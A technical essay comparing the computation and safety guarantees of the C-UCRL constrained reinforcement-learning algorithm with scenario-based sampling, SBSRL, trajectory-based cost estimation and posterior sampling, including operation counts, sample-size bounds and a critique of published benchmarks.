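C-UCRL only has to solve a small linear program from time to time, so it may need less computation than methods based on random sampling. Zheng and Ratliff don't make this claim or report running times, so the comparison has to rest on counting operations. The result depends on whether the other method samples models on which it imposes the cost limit, trajectories from which it estimates a policy's cost, or a single model from the agent's current beliefs.

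### How much work C-UCRL does

C-UCRL solves one program per episode. The program has SA variables and S + 1 + m constraints: one flow-balance equation per state, one equation for the total, and one inequality per cost limit. In the three-state example, that is 6 variables and 5 constraints. With h = 1,000, the agent solves exactly 24 programs in a run of 300,000 steps. The number of programs grows as √T, so a run four times as long needs about twice as many.

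Interior-point methods, a common way to solve linear programs, take roughly q²·n multiplications per iteration for n variables and q constraints if the solver doesn't exploit zeros. A program typically needs a few dozen iterations, so the 24 programs take about 100,000 multiplications in total. Recording the data takes more arithmetic than planning, because the agent updates a visit count and two averages at each of the 300,000 steps.

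The programs also don't grow as data accumulate, since each needs only the current counts and averages, but they do grow with the number of states. With 1,000 states and four actions, one iteration takes about 4 billion multiplications. A program needs about 30 iterations, which take about 12 seconds on a machine that performs 10 billion multiplications per second. Most states lead directly to only a few others, so most transition probabilities are zero, and a solver that skips them can be much faster.

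### Imposing the limit on randomly drawn costs

The scenario approach is a general way to handle constraints with uncertain coefficients. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 2006 paper by Calafiore and Campi on robust control. Applied to C-UCRL's problem, it would draw N cost tables at random from the confidence intervals and require the policy to meet the limit under each of them:

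Σ c⁽ʲ⁾(s,a) y(s,a) ≤ d for j = 1, …, N

Suppose a policy chosen in advance breaks the limit under more than a fraction ε of all possible draws. The chance that none of the N draws reveals this is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. But the program chooses its policy after seeing the draws, and the more freedom it has, the more easily it can find a policy that suits these particular draws and fails under others. A standard bound for convex programs with n free variables is therefore

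N ≥ (2/ε) · ( log(1/β) + n )

With this many draws, the probability is at least 1 − β that the chosen policy breaks the limit under at most a fraction ε of new draws.

In the three-state example, the equations leave three of the six time shares free. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the formula gives 1,061 draws, and a sharper version based on the binomial distribution gives about 530. With 1,000 states and four actions, 3,000 variables are free, and the formula gives about 600,000 draws. Each draw adds a constraint with up to 4,000 coefficients.

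C-UCRL needs one constraint instead, because the table with every cost at its upper bound is the worst in the box for any policy. This constraint also gives a stronger guarantee, since it covers every table in the box rather than 99% of the draws.

Random draws rarely come close to the corner. If the draws are uniform and independent, the chance that all six costs land in the top tenth of their intervals is one in a million. With 40 state-action pairs, it is 1 in 10⁴⁰. The sampled program would therefore often permit more reward than C-UCRL's, but the true costs could lie in the part of the box that the draws missed. Vignola and colleagues point out that the scenario approach gives a small chance of violation under the sampling distribution. It doesn't guarantee safety under the true costs, which are fixed and unknown and may not have come from that distribution.

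### Sampled models of continuous dynamics

Sampling becomes useful when no one can write down the worst case. Vignola and colleagues study such a problem, in which the agent has continuous states and actions. Taking action a in state x leads to the next state f(x,a) plus Gaussian noise, where f is unknown. The agent learns in episodes of H steps, and every policy it runs must have an expected total cost of at most d per episode.

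The unknown is now a function, and no single function is worst for every policy. Suppose a car may turn slightly further left than its model predicts. This error is dangerous if the policy passes an obstacle on the right, because it brings the car closer to the obstacle, but harmless if the policy passes on the left. The worst function therefore can't be computed before the policy is known. Finding it for each candidate policy is generally intractable, and earlier methods approximate it with heuristics or add penalties for uncertainty.

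The algorithm of Vignola and colleagues, SBSRL, uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The designer supplies a prior mean, for example from a simulator, and a kernel that describes how similar f is at nearby points. SBSRL then works as follows:

1. Before the first episode, it draws M functions from the Gaussian process.
2. In each episode, it clips every function to the current confidence band around the estimated dynamics, so that the functions agree with the data.
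3. It looks for the policy with the highest reward under the mean model, subject to an expected cost of at most d − Δ′ under each of the M functions, where Δ′ is a safety margin.
4. The policy must also visit sufficiently uncertain states and actions. The uncertainty summed along its expected path has to exceed a threshold.
5. The agent runs the policy, updates the Gaussian process and repeats. When no policy meets all the requirements, it drops the uncertainty requirement and returns the best remaining policy.

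The safety proof requires at least one of the M functions to be within a distance ζ of the true f everywhere. Let p be a lower bound on the chance that a single draw is this close. All M draws miss with probability at most (1 − p)ᴹ, and setting this to δ gives the required number:

M ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − p), where p = exp( −n·(B²/2 + φ(ζ)) )

Here n is the number of state coordinates, B bounds how much the true dynamics differ from the prior mean, and exp(−φ(ζ)) is the chance that a random function with mean zero stays within ζ of zero everywhere. The margin Δ′ covers the remaining difference between the closest function and f. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy that SBSRL runs then stays within the limit.

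This conclusion is stronger than the one the scenario approach would give, because it applies to a fixed f. However, M can be very large. For δ = 0.1, B = 2 and φ(ζ) = 3, M is about 51,000 with two state coordinates and 1.1 billion with four.

The required distance ζ is also very small in practice. If C is the largest cost of a single step and σ the standard deviation of the noise, the margin is

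Δ′ = ζ · √n · H² · C / σ

and it must be smaller than the slack of the initial safe policy. With two coordinates, 50 steps, C = 1, σ = 0.1 and a slack of 5 per episode, ζ has to be below 0.00014, about 1/700 of the noise. Such a small ζ makes φ(ζ) larger, and M grows exponentially with φ(ζ).

Like C-UCRL, SBSRL needs a known safe start. At least one policy must be within the limit, with some slack, under every function the prior allows. Vignola and colleagues also prove that SBSRL stops after finitely many episodes, with a reward within a chosen ε of the best it can reach. SBSRL can reach a policy only if a continuous path of safe policies connects it to the initial safe ones. C-UCRL doesn't have this problem, because any mixture of two safe tables of time shares also meets the limit, so a straight line of safe tables connects the baseline to the best safe policy.

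### How SBSRL performs with few samples

Vignola and colleagues used M = 30 samples, far fewer than the theory requires, in two simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. Over five random seeds, SBSRL stayed within the limit at every iteration and came close to the best possible reward. A version that imposed the limit only on the mean model exceeded the limit in both tasks. Each experiment took less than 90 minutes on one GPU.

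These results support imposing the limit on several models, but the theorem doesn't cover them. The main experiments use a small M and draw each simulated transition independently, whereas the proof requires complete functions. The planner also replaces the constraints with fixed penalties for exceeding them. Of the three ways of sampling compared separately on the cart task, only redrawing the functions after each episode led to violations, which were small.

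For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replace the Gaussian process, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of data points, with five neural networks. They trained this version on 25,000 recorded transitions of a remote-controlled race car, then let it learn for 75 episodes on the real car. The safety limit applied to the kinetic energy lost in collisions with tyres. In three runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used the average of the networks lost more energy in collisions. The researchers describe the neural-network version as a heuristic without the guarantees of the original.

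C-UCRL needs much less computation than this, but it couldn't replace SBSRL on these tasks because their states are continuous and their dynamics are unknown. If the dynamics are known, SBSRL has nothing to sample.

But its exploration requirement would be easy to add to C-UCRL. The average confidence width of a policy is Σ w(s,a) y(s,a), which is linear in the time shares, so a lower bound on it adds only one constraint to the linear program. In the earlier example where the agent stays only in state 1, the average width is about 0.032. Requiring at least 0.04 would make the agent also spend some time staying in the other two states. The safety proof would still hold, because an extra constraint can't make an unsafe policy feasible.

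### Estimating a policy's cost from trajectories

Policy-gradient methods represent the policy with adjustable parameters, often the weights of a neural network. They run the policy, use the resulting trajectories to estimate how each parameter affects reward and cost, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the policy. The trajectories can come from a simulator or the real environment.

An agent that knows the transitions can solve the flow-balance equations instead. In the three-state example, solving them gives an average cost of exactly 0.2 for a policy that navigates with probability 2/3 in every state.

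A simulation only approximates this value. On each step, the agent moves with probability 2/3, and moves cost 0.3 on average. Even if the simulator uses the exact mean costs, the standard error of the average after n steps is about 0.14/√n. Reducing it to 0.001 takes 20,000 simulated steps, and reducing it to 0.0001 takes 2 million, while the exact calculation takes a few dozen operations.

More generally, if each trajectory's average cost lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 15,000 independent trajectories are enough to estimate its expected value to within 0.01 with 90% confidence. Each further decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as many trajectories.

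The difference grows during optimisation. A policy-gradient method needs new estimates after every policy update, so 1,000 updates with 20,000 steps each take 20 million steps. The linear program searches all policies at once. Trajectory estimates also need a safety margin, because an optimiser tends to select policies whose estimated costs are low by chance. In the example, a margin of three standard errors, or 0.003, would lower the average reward by 0.006.

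The exact calculation removes only the sampling error in the time shares. The costs are still estimated from noisy observations, so either method would need the pessimistic values. Trajectories from the real environment measure the actual costs, but the agent can collect them only by running a policy it hasn't yet shown to be safe.

Sampling error also affects the evaluation of safe algorithms. Vignola and colleagues note that an expected cost can only be estimated, since computing it exactly would require infinitely many trajectories. Their comparison of sampling methods averages five trajectories per episode. The standard error is then 45% of the standard deviation between trajectories, so an expected cost slightly above the limit could easily go unnoticed.

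Sampling has the advantage on large problems. Solving S equations directly takes on the order of S³ operations, or about 700 million for 1,000 states and a thousand times as many for 10,000. The number of trajectories required by Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on S. With millions of states, simulating a policy may therefore be practical even when the exact calculation is not, provided the policy doesn't take too long to settle.

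### Posterior sampling

In posterior sampling, the agent starts with a probability distribution over possible models and updates it with its data. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one model from this distribution and follows the best policy for that model. While the agent knows little, the draws vary widely, so it tries different policies.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Posterior Sampling for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2022) applies posterior sampling to CMDPs with unknown transitions. The agent draws a transition table and puts it into the ordinary linear program, together with the average observed rewards and costs. The program has SA variables, as in C-UCRL. Drawing the table takes S²A random numbers, which is 18 in the three-state example and 4 million with 1,000 states and four actions. This usually takes much less computation than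 solving the program.

C-UCRL therefore does not need noticeably less computation per program. It may solve fewer programs, but only because of its episode schedule. In PSConRL, the later algorithm from *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, an episode can be at most one step longer than the previous one, so a run of 300,000 steps contains at least 770 episodes, compared with C-UCRL's 24 for h = 1,000. The 2022 algorithm starts a new episode only when the visits to some state-action pair have doubled, which can happen at most about 115 times in the three-state example.

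### Which methods posterior sampling is cheaper than

Provodin and colleagues claim that posterior sampling takes less computation than optimistic algorithms that choose a policy and a plausible transition table together. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* adds the condition that drawing from the posterior must itself take little computation. C-UCRL is optimistic only about rewards and never searches over transition tables, so the argument doesn't apply to it. *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* rates both C-UCRL and PSConRL as computationally "efficient".

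The same paper gives operation counts for two slower algorithms. UCRL-CMDP, by Singh and colleagues, takes on the order of (S²A)⁴ operations per episode. In a grid world with four actions, this is about 10¹² operations for 16 states and 7 × 10¹⁶ for 64 states. The other algorithm approximates the endless process by finite episodes and takes about (S·A·T^(1/3))² operations per episode, or 41 million for 16 states and a million steps. The researchers ran both only on the smallest grid, and they report no running times for any algorithm.

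Part of UCRL-CMDP's disadvantage comes from solving its optimisation problem in nonlinear form. The extended linear program described earlier makes the optimistic problem practical to solve, with only 1,024 variables for the 16-state grid. Posterior sampling still takes less computation because it needs only 64 variables.

### Regret and violations of posterior sampling

Posterior sampling is not δ-safe because it can underestimate costs. If an agent in the three-state example knew the transitions and knew that staying was free, but sampled the other costs from a distribution centred on their true means, the sampled cost of a lap would be too low about half of the time. The agent would then navigate too often and exceed the limit, which pessimistic costs prevent.

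A sampled model may also have no policy that meets the cost limit. *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a two-state process. Each step in the first state has a reward and a cost of 1, and steps in the second have neither. In the first state, the agent can stay or try to leave, which works 90% of the time. It always returns from the second state after one step. (The printed transitions contain an error, but this version fits the described behaviour and the limit.) If the agent always tries to leave, its average cost is 1/1.9, or about 0.526, just below the limit of 0.5275.

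If the sampled probability of leaving the first state is below about 0.896, no policy meets the limit in the sampled model. An earlier algorithm then ignores the limit and stays in the first state, where it learns nothing about leaving. In simulations, this algorithm far exceeded the limit. PSConRL heads for the state it has visited least often, so it tries to leave and can correct its estimate. C-UCRL can fall back on its baseline when this happens.

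PSConRL's guarantee is Bayesian, so it holds on average over problems drawn from the prior distribution. Ignoring logarithms, its bounds on regret and on violations are both of order D·S·√(AT), where D is the diameter. These bounds grow more slowly with T than C-UCRL's T^(3/4), and the agent doesn't need to know a safe policy or the transitions. But the constants are large. In the three-state example, one term of the bound, 49·D·S·√(AT·log(AT)), is about 830,000 after 300,000 steps, while the agent can lose at most 1 per step, or 300,000 in total.

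The theorem also needs a correction. It defines the violation as the sum of [c(sₜ,aₜ) − d]₊ over all steps. As with the step-wise limit discussed earlier, this sum grows linearly with time even for the best policy in the three-state example, so no algorithm that approaches that policy can keep it to order √T. The proof drops the positive-part brackets, so it bounds only the soft violation.

### The benchmarks, and C-UCRL's place in them

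*Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* compares PSConRL with C-UCRL and the two slower algorithms in three grid worlds. In each one, the best policy mixes a fast route and a safe one. Two of the grid worlds are versions of Zheng and Ratliff's Mars rover. In the third, called Box, a box blocks the agent's way. On the fast route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved, and incurs a cost of 1 on every step while the box is there.

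| Grid world | Cost limit | Runs | C-UCRL compared with PSConRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, 4 × 4 | 0.2 | 50 | Higher regret, similar violations |
| Mars rover, 8 × 8 | 0.1 | 30 | Higher regret, similar violations |
| Box | 0.6 | 30 | Regret grows almost in proportion to time |

In Box, C-UCRL learned the safe route and kept using it. Provodin and colleagues had found the same in 2022, with a cost limit of 0.2. Their two optimistic algorithms reached the reward of the safe route after about 600,000 steps and then stopped improving, while posterior sampling slowly approached the optimum. The differences in average reward were small. In the Mars rover worlds, all algorithms found the optimum, and one that was optimistic about both rewards and costs found it fastest.

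These experiments used a modified version of Zheng and Ratliff's C-UCRL. To compare the algorithms on equal terms, the researchers had each one estimate the transitions, and they replaced C-UCRL's safe baseline with a random policy. In the 2022 experiments, they also used a "bonus coefficient" of 0.01 in the Mars rover worlds and 0.5 in Box. If this coefficient multiplies the confidence width, as its name suggests, the Mars rover intervals were one hundredth as wide as the theory requires.

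These changes remove the conditions that C-UCRL's safety proof requires, so the absence of violations in the 2022 Mars rover runs doesn't confirm the guarantee. The regret comparison shows that C-UCRL's approach can perform poorly where exploration is hard and the agent must also learn the transitions, but it doesn't test C-UCRL with known transitions.

### When there are too many states

A linear program needs a finite list of states, so a designer would have to divide a continuous state space into cells to use C-UCRL. With 100 values per coordinate and five actions, a pendulum described by its angle and speed has 10,000 states, and the program has 50,000 variables. A good solver can handle this. A pole on a cart has four coordinates, which gives 100 million states and 500 million variables.

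Learning becomes impractical even sooner than planning, because C-UCRL learns about each state-action pair separately. For the pendulum, a confidence width of 0.2 takes about 845 visits to each pair, or 42 million steps in total, even if the agent could spread its visits evenly. At the race car's rate of 60 steps per second, this would take eight days. Reaching the same width for the cart would take about 350 years. The Gaussian process and the neural networks avoid this by using each observation to learn about similar states too. A grid also makes the transition table only approximate, so C-UCRL's safety proof no longer applies exactly.

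Provodin and colleagues say the linear program may be computationally heavy when there are many states or actions, and propose a version of posterior sampling that avoids it. This version combines reward and cost with a multiplier, then finds the best policy by dynamic programming, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. One round of updates takes S²A multiplications. With 1,000 states and four actions, that is 4 million, compared with about 4 billion for an interior-point iteration that doesn't exploit zeros. In their experiments, this version took longer to converge than the one with the linear program.

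C-UCRL could use the same shortcut without losing its guarantee. Because the agent knows the transitions, it can adjust the multiplier many times in its own calculations, using pessimistic costs, and average the time shares of the resulting policies. It would then run only the policy derived from that average, after checking that its pessimistic cost is within the limit. C-UCRL could then handle more states, but it would still need separate data for each state-action pair.

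C-UCRL therefore needs less computation than methods that impose the limit on many sampled cost tables. It also needs less than trajectory estimates when there are few enough states for an exact calculation. It has no such advantage over posterior sampling, which solves a program of the same size. In large or continuous problems, sampling is often the only practical option.
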